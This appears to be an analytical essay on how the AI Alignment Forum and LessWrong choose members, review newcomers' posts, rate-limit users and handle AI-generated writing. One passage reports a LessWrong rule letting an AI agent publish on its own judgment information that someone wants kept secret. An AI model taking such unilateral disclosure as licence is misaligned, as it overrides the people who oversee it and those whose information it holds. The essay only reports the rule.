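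Publishing on LessWrong in the meantime deals with Habryka's worry about wasted effort, because a rejected author still has a post that people can read and vote on. It also helps the reviewers, because the team takes discussion by several members on LessWrong as a sign that a piece belongs on the Forum. Members can therefore influence the decision without working through a queue.

An outsider's post can now reach the Forum by two routes. Authors who submit on the Forum get a decision and a reason, while those who post on LessWrong still depend on someone noticing the post, unless they contact the team and ask. Neither route works for an academic who doesn't want their work on LessWrong. Habryka considered letting authors choose to appear on the Forum or nowhere, but he expected this to be messy.

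The AI Alignment Forum still had a queue for non-members' submissions in 2026. In February, authors could see their pending submissions on their profile, according to the forum's confirmation page, *AF Non Member Submission Success*. In August, the forum still promised non-members a decision within three days and a sentence of explanation. The team does not mention LessWrong's first-post review in either place, though that review may delay a complete newcomer's piece from appearing anywhere.

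The AI Alignment Forum's comment box is less misleading to outsiders than it was in 2021, because there is now a place for their comments. In April 2026, the forum's *Scoring Rule* discussion page still showed a comment box and a Submit button to a visitor who wasn't logged in.

These notices are better evidence of the rules than of what the team does. The team has let other parts of the site's documentation go out of date. Readers pointed out that the introductory reading list in the FAQ had nothing on interpretability, and a team member replied that he had been meaning to update it. In 2026 the AI Alignment Forum's information page still recommended the same four series of posts. Neither the FAQ nor the notices say how many submissions there are, what share reviewers accept or how long reviews take. Reviewing promptly may also have become harder. In its 2025 fundraising appeal, Lightcone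 Infrastructure, which runs both sites, wrote that new content on LessWrong had more than tripled and that enforcing its policy on AI-generated text had become far more work. It also spent about eight staff months rebuilding the code that the sites share.

Everything on the Forum also appears on LessWrong, so people who post on the Forum have to meet LessWrong's expectations of writers. When the moderators raised those expectations in 2023, one user thought it strange that someone might need to know LessWrong's founding essays to post about the inner workings of neural networks on the Alignment Forum. Habryka answered that nearly everyone in the field had read those essays when the Forum began, but the field had since grown much bigger. He now rather wished that alignment researchers had another forum to go to, so that LessWrong would have more freedom to shape its own culture. He expected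 changes within months. The team might rename the Forum, start a broader and more independent one, or close it and let other people fill the gap. In 2026 the Forum still had its old name and was still a subset of LessWrong.

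## Choosing members

Members of the Alignment Forum can add their own work and other people's to it, but non-members need someone else to add theirs. Whoever chooses the members therefore also influences what everyone reads there. The team has kept the group small from the start, and its public guidance is vague about the standard for joining.

### The stated criteria

In its 2021 FAQ, the AI Alignment Forum reserves direct participation for "deeply established researchers in the field". The team advises people who want to join to post a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong and take part in the discussions there. If members or administrators keep promoting someone's contributions, the team may offer that person membership. An offer is likely only after several members are excited to see the person's work, but the team doesn't say how many, or how it learns of their interest.

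A moderator described the routes more loosely when a newly approved member asked why he had let them in. He had gone through some old applications shortly before MIRI's summer fellows were due to post their ideas, and thought he had approved three or four people. He said people usually got in by writing good LessWrong comments that someone promoted, doing alignment work that he recognised and thought good, or attending an event whose attendees the team thought should be members. He found it hard to explain what made a comment helpful.

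A stranger with enough time can write good comments, but being recognised depends on what the moderator has read and whom he has met, and admission through an event depends on who chose its participants. The FAQ doesn't mention recognition or events as routes to membership. The person who opened the exchange was happy for moderators to use their judgement, but thought more detail would encourage people to work towards the level the team expected.

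When the AI Alignment Forum launched in 2018, its developers were arranging for one moderator each from MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and CHAI, an AI safety research centre at Berkeley, to invite members. They reasoned that these moderators would know the field and their own colleagues much better than the developers did. The plan would also have made it easier to join from those four organisations than from anywhere else. By 2021 the team said that an independent board, with representatives of major research organisations, oversaw major decisions, but it did not say whether the board helped choose members.

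In 2026 the AI Alignment Forum still gave its membership as 50 to 100, as it had since 2018. One estimate on LessWrong puts the number of full-time technical AI safety researchers at about 300 in 2022 and 600 in 2025. If the Forum had 100 members, all working full-time in the field, they would be one sixth of the 2025 total. By the team's own figures, the members at launch could have included almost everyone in the field.

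### Peter Hase's applications

Peter Hase, a doctoral student who worked on interpretability, complained about his experience with the Forum in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* (2021).

Hase began work on his survey of interpretability research in August 2020, and Owen Shen, already a Forum member, joined him. Hase applied for membership through the website twice that year. He heard nothing after the first application, so he added more about his research and studies to the second, but heard nothing about that one either.

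In December, Shen wrote to a moderator he knew, who suggested that he and Hase post the survey on LessWrong so that the team could promote it. They declined because Shen could post it on the Forum himself. Hase also had a general academic audience, and didn't want the survey to appear only on LessWrong, which he thought most newcomers would see as a place for discussing rationality. Some time before April, Hase applied again, explained that he was writing with a member, and got no reply.

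Shen contacted a moderator again the week before he and Hase published the survey. Hase learned only then, probably six months after his first application, that people mainly became members by posting on LessWrong until the team noticed them. The moderator offered to list Hase as a co-author, and Shen posted the survey in April 2021, but Hase could not answer comments on the Forum.

A week or two later Hase asked, through Shen, whether the survey had changed anything. A moderator replied that the team would not make him a member, and that he would get the same attention on LessWrong. It then emerged that nobody was responsible for admitting members at the time. The moderator didn't want to decide alone and offered to consult the team. Soon after, they said they would be too busy for a few weeks and suggested another moderator. Hase wrote his public complaint instead.

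He did not object to a high standard, but he wanted the team to publish it and to have moderators whom applicants could reach. He said he had only been able to get an answer through a personal connection. Knowing Shen also helped him publish the survey, which went onto the Forum without review because Shen was a member.

Hase also worried that the link with LessWrong could help turn AI safety into a partisan issue, as had happened with climate change. LessWrong gave prominence to essays by the blogger Scott Alexander. Hase liked them, but Alexander had become a controversial figure after coverage in *The New York Times*. Habryka called the concern valid. He said his team had discussed it with people at length before the launch and decided that the link was worth the risk.

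### Habryka's reply

Habryka apologised and explained that the form on the website was not really an application. On the form, the team said that it accepted very few new members and invited people to link to their work so that it could take this into account "in any future decisions". The team didn't answer these forms but consulted them when it decided to invite a new group of members. Habryka suggested "information submission" as a better name.

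Hase accepted this but said he had expected a reply when he submitted the form. The team had encouraged the mistake by calling it "a small application form" in the launch FAQ and inviting full-time researchers in adjacent fields to use it.

Habryka's main defence was that members are more like curators than authors, and that most people with posts on the Forum were not members. Hase called this "a huge shift in concepts" and asked the team to explain it on the site. Under this view, the team could refuse someone whose research they admired because they doubted that the person would choose other people's work well.

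But the team judged candidates as authors, not as curators. Habryka said it almost never invited anyone without a long record of alignment contributions that the team thought good. A good author may be a poor judge of other people's work, and this standard would usually exclude a careful judge who had written little. The moderator who looked for people whose comments he would reliably promote was also judging them as authors.

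Habryka blamed some of the delay on how Shen had got in touch. Shen had sent Facebook messages to Ben Pace, who seems to have treated them as a chat between friends and was busy with other projects both times. Habryka described Pace as only marginally involved with the Forum and said that the site's own chat button would usually have brought an answer within a day. An outsider could hardly have known this, since the launch FAQ listed Pace as one of the Forum's four developers. The explanation also doesn't cover Hase's applications, which he had sent through the website and which went unanswered because that was the policy.

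When Hase asked whether his record was good enough, Habryka said the team had considered him and decided that he didn't yet meet the standard. Habryka called the survey "great", but said Hase would need more highly relevant papers or excellent references. Before making a final decision, the team would probably ask other people in the field whether they had found his work valuable. Much of that work was on transparency, an area where the moderators may have had a blind spot. Habryka had recently come to think transparency research was more important, and said he might later "feel really silly" about the refusal.

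Hase's later career gives some reason to think so. His website lists two papers accepted at major conferences later in 2021, a Google doctoral fellowship and an invited talk at CHAI, one of the organisations the Forum drew its members from. A language-processing conference also named him an outstanding reviewer that year. According to his Schmidt Sciences staff profile, he has since worked at Anthropic, Google and Meta, held senior editorial roles at several conferences and joined the funder's interpretability programme.

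Much of this came after the refusal, so the moderators could not have considered it. Success in machine learning also doesn't prove he would have chosen good posts for the Forum. But reviewing and editing are similar to curating, and other institutions repeatedly trusted his judgement of papers. The refusal was probably a false rejection, although one case can't show how common such mistakes were.

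### What changed

Habryka promised to fix the problems that had prevented Hase from answering comments and had misled other visitors, and to explain the system better. He also outlined a queue for submissions from non-members, which the team introduced that August.

The new FAQ contained some of what Hase had asked for, including the comparison with curators. The instructions for joining no longer mentioned an application form. The team did not publish an acceptance rate or examples of records that had been good enough, although Hase had asked for one or the other. It promised a decision and a reason for submitted posts, but not for membership.

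One of the people who helped design the Forum said the team kept the bar for membership very high and, "by necessity", opaque because it is difficult to know who will make a suitable member. The team tried to compensate by making membership matter as little as possible, giving outsiders a good route through LessWrong. He admitted that this was not working very well.

The queue later improved the route for outsiders. He had also wondered whether a high standard could be transparent, and Hase's suggestion seems a reasonable answer. A team that can't write a rule can still describe a few people it admitted and the work that persuaded it. Future applicants could then compare themselves with these examples, and the moderators could still make exceptions.

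### Whether the Forum was closed

Hase and Habryka also disagreed about whether the Forum was closed. Hase meant that an ordinary person had no way to become a member, since nobody was processing applications. Habryka took him to mean that the Forum had a high bar for what appeared on it. Habryka thought a high bar was normal, and asked which other field had a similar forum without strict membership.

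Hase replied that academic discussion is open in the sense that matters, because anyone can submit a paper, get it accepted and attend the conference. He had found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference and discuss it there with other researchers than to get a post onto the Forum.

Habryka objected to Hase's comparison. He said that posting on LessWrong, perhaps with a message to an administrator, was the equivalent of submitting a paper, and was much easier than getting into a journal. Membership, he argued, was more like a seat on a conference committee or a journal's editorial board, and journals are even less open about how they fill those seats. He added that journals rarely let readers comment, and that conferences allow discussion but are much harder than LessWrong to get into without an academic background.

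Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher, had written one of the Forum's recommended introductions to alignment. He agreed with Habryka on the facts but still expected academics to see the Forum as harder to write for than a journal or conference.

Shah offered two possible defenses of the Forum. One was that it resembles the conversations researchers have at a conference, which are usually private. The other was that conferences are less open than they claim, because authors have to follow conventions that only insiders know and that often have little to do with quality. He doubted that either would persuade academics, because most of them don't accept the point about conventions, and people who don't follow the Forum wouldn't think of it as a conversation. Hase's survey was not a conversation, since he could have published it in a journal.

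Each comparison fits some of what a member or an outsider could do:

| Activity | Who may do it | Who decides | What a rejected person gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submit a paper to a journal or conference | Anyone | Editors and reviewers | A decision, usually with reasons |
| Join an editorial board | People the editors choose | Editors | Often nothing |
| Talk to researchers at a conference | People who attend | Each researcher | No formal decision |
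| Post on LessWrong and hope for promotion, early 2021 | Any account holder, subject to moderation | Members and administrators, if they notice | Nothing, unless the author asks |
| Apply for Forum membership, early 2021 | Anyone with an account | The team, when it next invites people | Nothing |

Habryka was right that LessWrong made it easier to publish and get answers from readers, and Hase was right that a journal commits itself to a decision, which the Forum did not do at the time. An editorial board is a good comparison for the power to promote but not for the ability to comment, because someone with no seat on a conference committee can still ask an author a question. On the Forum, a researcher needed a member's privileges, or someone else's approval, before a question appeared.

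Shah later said it would be better to drop the word "closed". After hearing Habryka's explanation, he thought the Forum was easier for the public to write for than academia. He hadn't thought of a LessWrong post as a submission, because he didn't know that anyone was making considered decisions about which ones to promote. Some posts got no such decision, as the moderators had admitted to the contributor whose work they had overlooked.

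Riedel and MacKinlay, who organise the new Alignment Journal, later wrote in *An Alignment Journal* that online publication is extremely fast but only the most popular work gets deep expert review. They also thought conference reviewing was rushed and weakly motivated, and wanted their journal to be as thorough as the best traditional ones. The journal started out closed in Hase's sense, inviting authors to submit and planning to open submissions to everyone in October 2026.

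### Ways to choose

Choosing members by invitation takes the least work. The organisers approach people whose work they know, and no applicants are left waiting for an answer. This works well when the field is small enough for the organisers to know nearly everyone, as alignment was in 2018. As the field grows, they tend to miss good people outside their own circle, who may never know whether they were considered.

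Sharing the choice of members among people with different knowledge can help. MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, set up an independent advisory board to choose mentors from 87 applicants for its winter 2025 cohort, an arrangement it called a "chain of trust". MATS also deliberately reduced the share of interpretability research that year, in favour of work on evaluating and overseeing AI systems. Selection always affects which subjects a group covers, and people can more easily question a choice that the organisers announce than one that results from the organisers' blind spots.

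Applications let organisers hear from people they have never met. The Tianxia Forum, for people interested in existential risk and China, asked for applicants who had spent about 20 hours engaging with the core ideas and who either were moderately fluent in Mandarin or had a strong focus on China. This standard is clear, but organisers can't easily check how many hours someone has spent reading, so they risk admitting people who don't meet it.

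Checking the quality of someone's research takes much longer. The alignment journal's organisers think it reasonable to pay reviewers about $3,000 per paper. A forum without that kind of money may do better to have no application form than to collect applications it can't answer.

With nomination, existing members vouch for new ones. The Alignment Forum does this informally by expecting several members to be excited about a candidate's work. Requiring more than one supporter makes it harder for a member to bring in a friend, but it favours people whose work many members happen to read. Suppose each member who reads a candidate's work has a 30% chance of supporting them, independently of the others, and the candidate needs two supporters. If ten members read the work, the chance of getting in is about 85%. If only three read it, the chance is about 22%, although the work is just as good. Researchers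 in a subfield with few members, as transparency research may have been in 2021, would have the lower chance.

The journal's organisers plan to let authors suggest reviewers, but as a modest safeguard against favouritism, editors will typically invite no more than one of the people suggested. Researchers will also be able to nominate themselves, and the editors will assess them like any other candidate. A forum could use both rules to choose its members.

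A trial provides the most direct evidence, because the organisers can watch how a person uses a member's privileges. However, they then have to take those privileges away from anyone who disappoints them. Habryka expected this to cause anger, partly because of his own internships. Employers had told him that a job offer was very unlikely, but he still felt frustrated when none came, and he felt tempted to get angry to improve his chances. Organisers who want to avoid that anger will tend to keep people they would not have invited, so trials probably lead to false acceptances unless someone is willing to refuse.

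A site can avoid personal decisions by automatically admitting anyone who reaches a certain karma score or completes a course. Rejected people know exactly what they lack, and moderators can't favour their friends. But a threshold rewards whatever is easy to count. On LessWrong, a karma threshold would favour people who post often or are popular with general readers, and would miss a specialist who had published elsewhere. People also learn to collect points, and Riedel and MacKinlay noted that Stack Overflow had repeatedly changed its thresholds to reduce this. A threshold can also be a minimum requirement that doesn't guarantee admission. AISST, a student AI safety group at Harvard, generally expects applicants to have completed an introductory fellowship, so newcomers know where to start and exceptions are still possible.

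Organisers can also use different selection methods for different permissions. The alignment journal has a senior editorial board for scholarly decisions, lets people volunteer as reviewers, and admits authors separately. The Alignment Forum instead grants the right to post without review together with the power to promote content, so the team has to judge whether each researcher who wants to comment freely would also be a good curator.

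## Setting the standard for newcomers when many arrive at once

The Alignment Forum can stay small only while LessWrong, which is open to everyone else, remains worth reading. LessWrong's moderators therefore need their own standard for newcomers. They apply it to people they have never heard of, usually based on one piece of writing, and the number of submissions can multiply within months.

### From sorting posts to rejecting them

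When posts about AI multiplied in 2022, the team first changed what readers saw, without changing the rules for writers. According to *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days*, the team feared that people with other interests would stop coming, and that discussion of AI would suffer without the reasoning habits the site tries to teach. Because there are about 400 founding essays, the team chose a selection that a newcomer could read in a weekend. It also rewrote the site's introductory page and planned to give posts on other subjects more prominence. Readers could already raise or lower the weight of any subject on their front page.

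These measures did not satisfy everyone. One reader said there was so much about AI that they read almost none of it and visited less often. Most posts seemed to repeat ideas they had seen before, and because writers seldom cited earlier work, the reader couldn't tell whether an author was adding to it or unknowingly repeating it. Another reader, who found discussion of AI catastrophe severely distressing, had hidden the whole subject but still came across it in untagged posts and passing references. A subject filter could not help the first reader, who wanted to see the good posts about AI, and it protected the second only when authors labelled their posts properly.

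By spring 2023, traffic to LessWrong had doubled in a year. The site ranked well in searches, many other sites linked to it, and some long-standing readers were posting for the first time because AI now felt urgent. One member of the team was also voting down many more new posts than before. Ruben Bloom, a team member who writes on the site as Ruby, attributed this to a change in how people found LessWrong. When it was obscure, they mostly came through related blogs or machine learning research and tended to fit in, but the new arrivals had less in common with existing members. The team didn't know whether the site's numbers would double or grow fivefold by the end of the year, and Bloom wanted defences in place before he found out.

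Until then, a moderator who thought a newcomer's post was poor had usually approved it and then downvoted it. This left the decision to the users, who collectively knew more than a few moderators did, but it also wasted their time. Bloom was sad whenever he saw an awful post with a score of −20, because several people must have opened it to vote it down. Even when such a post was hidden from the main list, it still appeared in searches and on subject pages. The team decided to reject more submissions before anyone else saw them.

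### How high to set the bar

Bloom described the choice with a rough scale of quality, which he said he had not thought about very hard:

| Level | Contribution |
|---|---|
| 0 | Spam |
| 1 | Written by a human |
| 2 | Written well enough, or at least in earnest |
| 3 | Not obviously wrong or confused |
| 4 | Beyond beginners' questions |
| 5 | New and interesting |
| 6 | The work of aspiring researchers and other serious participants |
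| 7 | The work of the very best researchers |

Moderators had been letting in almost everything at level 2 or above, including work they thought was bad. Bloom proposed requiring a level somewhere between 2.5 and 4, and raising it further if a larger wave of newcomers came.

The levels measure different things. Level 2 is about clarity, level 3 about correctness, level 4 about background knowledge and level 5 about originality, while the top two describe the author. An expert on neural networks who had never read an introduction to alignment might write something new and interesting that still failed level 4. One commenter wanted the team to distinguish between people who ask basic questions, people who don't know the basics, and people who know the basics and criticise them, and thought the last group very valuable. A moderator strongly agreed, though some users whom the site has turned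 away or slowed down believe the real reason was that they disagreed.

Bloom argued that the right standard for newcomers depends on how many there are. A stricter standard lets in fewer bad newcomers but turns away more good ones, so he asked which mistake would do the site less harm. If few newcomers arrive, the site can absorb some bad ones, so moderators should err towards accepting. If ten times as many arrive, moderators may have to turn away a lot of good work to keep the bad work from taking over.

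Suppose, for example, that established users write 30 posts a week, all good, and that 10% of newcomers' posts are good. Suppose also that a lenient review accepts 90% of the good newcomer posts and 30% of the bad ones, while a strict review accepts 60% of the good and 5% of the bad.

| Newcomer posts a week | Review | Good ones accepted | Bad ones accepted | Bad posts as a share of the site | Good ones rejected |
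|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Lenient | 3.6 | 10.8 | 24% | 0.4 |
| 40 | Strict | 2.4 | 1.8 | 5% | 1.6 |
| 400 | Lenient | 36 | 108 | 62% | 4 |
| 400 | Strict | 24 | 18 | 25% | 16 |

When newcomers submit 40 posts, the lenient review leaves about one bad post in four on the site, which many readers would tolerate. When they submit 400, it leaves the site with mostly bad posts. The strict review brings the share of bad posts back to 25%, but it rejects 16 of the 40 good posts that newcomers wrote that week.

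However, switching from the lenient review to the strict one keeps out 7.5 bad posts for each additional good post it loses, whether 40 or 400 posts arrive. If every bad post did the same amount of harm, a larger volume would be no reason to raise the standard. Bloom's argument therefore also needs bad posts to do more harm where there are already many of them. He gave a plausible reason to think they do. Established users pass on the site's habits to newcomers, which they can do when newcomers roughly replace the people who leave, but not when too many arrive at once.

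He suspected that newcomers were also less suited to the site, which would support a higher standard without any such assumption. If only 5% of newcomers' posts were good, the strict review would keep out about 16 bad posts for each additional good one it rejected. So a moderator should watch the quality of submissions as well as the number, and a surge of capable newcomers might call for no change in the standard.

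One user suggested something like a lottery for new accounts when more people wanted to join than the site could absorb. In this example, drawing 40 of the 400 posts at random and reviewing them leniently would also give a site with 24% bad posts. But it would lose about 36 of the 40 good newcomer posts, while strict review would lose only 16, even with a reviewer whose judgement is fairly poor.

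### A newcomer's first post

Moderators' judgement is fixed in the table, but it probably gets worse as submissions increase and they have less time for each one. The team responded by asking newcomers to make their work easier to judge. In a draft guideline, it told them to explain in about three sentences who a post was for and what its main point was. The team compared a first post to an admissions essay. One moderator preferred not to take fiction from new users until they had posted something else, because he couldn't tell from the opening paragraphs whether a story was any good.

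These requests are sensible, but they favour work that a stranger can assess quickly. A busy moderator is likely to reject a long argument whose value becomes clear only at the end, even if it is excellent. The team warned newcomers about this and advised them to start with something short, so that they wouldn't write thousands of words only to hear about one serious problem.

*[New] Rejected Content Section* (2023) describes the procedure. A moderator who rejects a first post or comment ticks one or more standard reasons, and the author receives a longer explanation of each. The reasons include beginner-level material about AI, muddled reasoning, an unclear introduction, and failure to address earlier discussion, which was the reader's complaint in 2022. Moderators often add their own message. Review also delays good contributions, and Bloom pointed out that the conversation may be over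 by the time a moderator approves someone's first comment.

The team also expected participants to have absorbed the principles in the founding essays, which run to more than half a million words. One team member acknowledged that people could learn the same principles elsewhere, such as from the physicist Richard Feynman's writing. Moderators can't easily tell what a stranger has absorbed. A user trying to build an automatic test with a language model doubted that anyone could really measure this, and another expected such a test to reward people for talking like readers of the essays.

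Everything the moderators reject goes into a public section of the site, usually with some indication of the reason. The team hoped a few people would look through the section and point out mistakes, or at least confirm that moderators were not rejecting work because they disagreed with it. Authors who object can write to the team, raise the matter in a monthly open thread or publish a post about moderation in general. The team said it was willing to listen but did not promise to change its decisions.

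One regular user who read the rejected posts said that they hurt his eyes and raised his respect for the moderators. They included an article in Chinese, a video message to Yudkowsky, and a post from someone who heard voices at night. There were also beginners' questions and stories about AI, which he would have accepted occasionally but not every day. His reaction is good evidence that moderators were getting the easy cases right, but little evidence about the hard ones, because a good post that moderators mistook for a confused one would also look confused to a reader skimming the rejected posts.

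Publishing the rejections embarrasses their authors, and Bloom said he had no good solution to that. Some newcomers may still prefer this to being voted down. One called the votes against their first posts jarring and said they would much rather have had a clear rejection with some friendly advice. They also asked people not to vote down rejected posts. The team argued that newcomers should now be less afraid to post, because the worst outcome was feedback from a moderator instead of a low score from many strangers.

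Beginners' questions were harder to deal with. Bloom at one point thought the site should reject nearly all of them, but he was uncomfortable excluding beginners completely. The team directed people to open threads for questions about AI, where established users could answer if they wanted to and everyone else could ignore them. Bloom also considered labeling posts where beginners were welcome and letting some users comment only on those posts.

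An open thread is in effect a small tier below the main site. Bloom was wary of building a larger one because he thought LessWrong's earlier division into a main section and a discussion section had gone badly. The user who had read the rejected posts warned that when basic questions in a thread became too frequent, only other enthusiastic beginners would answer them.

### Rate limits

First-post review does nothing about people who pass it and then write a lot of poor comments. The team's only tool for dealing with them had been bans, which Bloom thought it had used too rarely because they felt so drastic. A rate limit slows people down without removing them and gives them a chance to show improvement.

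The limits became automatic in June 2023. Raymond Arnold explained them in *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong* (2023). Moderators were then looking over about 20 posts and comments a day from fairly new users, and he chose the thresholds partly from that experience. The software looks at a user's total karma, at the "recent karma" from their last 20 posts and comments, and at how many different people have voted against them. In January 2025 the main limits were these:

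| User | Posts | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Total karma below 5 | 2 a week | 3 a day |
| Total karma of −1 or less | 1 every two weeks | 1 a day |
| Recent karma of −5 or less, from at least 4 downvoters | No further limit | 1 a day |
| Recent karma of −15 or less, from at least 4 downvoters | 1 a week | 1 every three days, if total karma is 500 or less |
| Recent karma of −30 or less, from at least 5 downvoters, with negative total karma | 1 every two weeks | 1 a week, if the votes concern the past month's work |

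New users therefore start with a limit on posting and commenting, and lose it once others have voted for their work. An early suggestion within the team was a stricter limit of one comment a day and one post a week. A user with negative total karma and a recent karma of −60 could publish one post every four weeks. Arnold later added that the escalating limits applied only to users with negative total karma, although his list still included several for users above zero. He called the explanation poor and hoped to improve it.

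The limit takes the number of downvoters into account so that one angry person cannot silence another, but this safeguard turned out to be weak. A member of the team conceded that people who write a lot collect downvoters even when most readers like their work. Such a person may already have enough downvoters for a single strong vote from an opponent to trigger the limit. One user said they had waited seven days to reply after a dispute over a comment they had written with AI help. A moderator who looked into it said that such a harsh limit after one exchange seemed "quite bad" and promised to discuss the numbers with colleagues.

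Another user gave advice on surviving the system, some of it presumably sarcastic. The user suggested never answering a foolish comment, because its writer may vote against the reply, and not stating a fact unless enough people already know it. Anyone already under the limit could write comments that nobody will vote on, to push the unpopular ones out of the last 20. These tactics, which the user had worked out from the published rules, all make discussion worse. The moderators answered that few people were affected and that they could manually limit anyone who gamed the system. Neither answer helps with people who stay silent because they are worried about the limit.

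The underlying difficulty is that the limits use votes to measure quality. By Arnold's own account, good posts that challenge LessWrong's consensus usually do very well, but poor posts usually gain a few votes if they agree with it and lose some if they disagree. The limits will therefore slow down a weak critic sooner than an equally weak supporter. Arnold thought reasonable people could disagree about whether the community's taste was good, but he mostly trusted the votes to identify what the site should have less of.

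Before the automatic limits existed, Bloom had also suspected that some rate limits amounted to 80% of a ban, even if they didn't feel that way to the moderators who imposed them. He suggested that ten comments a week might be better than one a day, because a person could use all ten in a single conversation. The January 2025 limits still counted comments by the day in most cases, so a newcomer who received four replies to their first argument could answer only three of them before the next day.

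The EA Forum's moderators adopted the same automatic limits, partly because they had noticed more new users posting a lot of low-quality AI-generated material.

### Machine-written text

Language models made moderation harder because a person could now produce a long, fluent post in seconds, while a moderator still needed minutes to see that it had no substance. In 2023, Bloom had put "written by a human" near the bottom of his scale, as something barely worth checking, but two years later it needed its own policy.

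*Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* (2025) barred first-time writers from submitting any text produced by a large language model (LLM). Established users could use a model as an assistant if they added significant value, checked what it wrote and vouched for the result. They also had to avoid the typical style of an AI assistant and spend at least one minute on every 50 words, or 20 minutes on a 1,000-word post. Nobody else could see how long a writer had spent, so the time requirement worked more as advice than as an enforceable rule. Writers could also put AI text in a labelled section that stayed folded until a reader opened it, where they did not need to worry about its quality.

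The team also set rules for AI agents, programs that can act on their own and might submit posts themselves. An agent must work with a person who puts in real effort, vouches for the result and posts it from a human's account. An agent can post alone only if it has information that few people know and has carefully concluded that publishing it would substantially improve humanity's prospects, even if someone wants it kept secret. The team thought this exception would most likely apply to a very advanced system whose existence was not public. One reader found it strange to see a forum rule that was not addressed to them. The team left these rules unchanged when it rewrote the rest of the policy in 2026.

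Other sites were having similar trouble. In *Wholly AI generated posts should not be allowed on the EA Forum*, a daily reader of that forum described finding 15 to 20 posts a day, mostly by brand-new users and often with long, vague titles. The reader wanted to give real newcomers a chance, but most of the long, complicated posts by unknown authors turned out to be fully AI-generated. Even reading the titles made them want to leave. This is a good argument that a gate would help newcomers too, since readers who have wasted enough time will stop opening posts by people they don't know. Rate limits based on votes do little here, because they take effect only after people have read an author's first bad post, and each of these authors might post only once.

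In November 2025, after record submissions and a large volume of AI-generated papers, SocArXiv, an open archive for social science papers, stopped accepting papers about AI for 90 days. It made exceptions for papers that a peer-reviewed journal had published or accepted, and case by case for empirical research on AI's effects in society. The aim was to let moderators reject papers faster and encourage the authors to go elsewhere. Moderators can apply a rule like this in seconds, but it also turns away good papers that people wrote themselves, and it doesn't stop machine-written papers on other subjects. LessWrong could not have adopted the rule without giving up AI, one of its central topics.

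SocArXiv released its new policy in March 2026. Philip Cohen, the archive's director, wrote that the organisers would insist on human judgement and would not defer to automated systems or enter a technological arms race. He promised to strive for fairness but not perfect consistency, and referred people with model-written papers to aiXiv, an archive that accepts them. LessWrong's team, by contrast, gave automated detection a larger role that same month.

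### The 2026 rule and its critics

*New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* (2026) changed the policy. The team admitted that its ban on the typical style of an AI assistant had in effect been a ban on AI writing, which it had enforced fairly consistently against new users and very inconsistently against established ones. Text now counts as a model's output if the model wrote it, even if a person then revised it, or if the model substantially revised a person's draft. Authors can include such text only in a marked block that names the model, or in a folded section. Light editing by a model, code, and facts or arguments found with a model's help are exempt.

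Software already scanned newcomers' posts, and it now also scans posts by approved users, whose work otherwise appears without review. It rejects any post that scores above a set level outside the marked blocks, and the team said it would lower that level. New users can use the blocks too, but a first post made up mostly of them is unlikely to be accepted.

The reason for the rule had also changed. The team wanted readers to know what a person believes. An author asked why they are so confident about a claim should not have to answer that a model wrote the sentence and that they are not confident. By this test, a mediocre human post can be acceptable when a well-argued machine-written one is not. Another moderator's reason was closer to the old concern with quality. In their view, a person who writes a sentence implicitly vouches that it is worth someone's time, and nobody does this for a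 model's sentence.

If detection is extended to established users, a larger share of rejections will probably be mistakes, even if the software is equally accurate for everyone. Suppose, again with invented figures, that it catches 90% of machine-written posts and wrongly flags 2% of human ones. If 60 of 100 newcomer posts are machine-written, it flags 54 of them and about one human post. If only 5 of 100 posts by established users are machine-written, it flags about 4.5 of those and two human posts, so nearly a third of its rejections are mistakes. Lowering the threshold for rejection increases that share. Established users can get a mistake corrected more easily, though, because the moderators know them.

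Outsiders can't easily tell how accurate the detector is. A critic of the policy cited a 2025 test in which GPTZero, a commercial detector, gave long human-written essays an average 14.75% chance of being machine-written. That figure is not the share of essays wrongly flagged, and the test used older models. One of LessWrong's moderators had written in 2025 that detection had become a lot harder within a month or two.

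Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, raised an awkward case. He often dictates a draft, gives the recording to Google's Gemini along with samples of his writing, and edits the result. He thought the new rule would require him to label four of his popular posts as AI output, and said he would have broken the rule or published them elsewhere. Habryka replied that transcription was different and that he hadn't had it in mind. Other moderators said the posts looked fine, and the site's detector had scored all four at zero.

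Nanda was relieved, but he pointed out that the rule as written still seemed to cover him. It did, because the team had listed revising a model's draft as one of the cases. The moderators' good opinion of his posts and the detector's failure to flag anything protected him. A lesser-known author who read the rule literally would either label everything or stay away, while one who ignored it and edited carefully would pass.

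He also suggested letting authors declare that they stood by a piece as fully as if they had written it. A moderator said that people, including users with high karma, were surprisingly bad at judging whether this was true, but he offered to check individual posts before publication. That is reasonable for a few authors, but if many accepted the offer, it would recreate the kind of queue that automation was supposed to reduce.

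People also disagreed about the labels. Nanda expected readers to take a marked block as a sign of worthless text. Habryka had tried to prevent this by making the blocks inconspicuous, with a different typeface and small markers at each end. Several readers then missed them, and at least one thought that only the opening sentence of the demonstration was machine-written. Habryka answered that the markers were for people who wanted to check, and that an obtrusive design would discourage authors from using the blocks. But an inconspicuous design doesn't remove the stigma. One reader approved of it because authors would use the blocks freely, which would show him whom to ignore.

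The strongest objection came from a user who argued that models would soon do useful alignment work, and that a label would group it with the rubbish. Anyone who produced good automated research would then also have to persuade people to read something marked as AI, which is a different skill and easier for people with a reputation. He wanted moderators to judge posts by their content, not their origin, and proposed giving users with at least 100 karma a kind of credit for responsible AI use, which they would lose if they abused it. He counted about 12 posts that moderators had rejected by hand for AI writing in six months, against 507 posts accepted in February 2026 alone, and concluded that the problem was small. But he left out automatic rejections, which he said were the vast majority, so his low count mainly reflects how much of the screening was automated.

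The moderator who answered him said that the rule restricted only unmarked text written by models, not research done with them. He asked the user to look at the rejected posts and say whether the site would be better with unmarked AI writing. He did not think that models in early 2026 could do alignment research without a human expert. Once they could, he expected most results to come first from AI companies, and he thought the team would then have to rethink far more than its posting rules.

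That reply does not help an unknown person with good results, whom LessWrong is supposed to serve when the Alignment Forum does not. But the rule asks fairly little of such a person. Someone who has spent weeks guiding a model through a research project can spend another day explaining the results in their own words, and will probably understand them better afterwards. The rule is harder on people who find writing difficult or who think in another language. After the 2025 policy, one user said they relied on Claude, Anthropic's model, to turn their thoughts into ordinary prose. They compared two of their comments in the same discussion. The one written with Claude's help had 13 votes, and the one they wrote alone had only their own vote.

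## Running closed workshops, shared offices, private channels and reading groups

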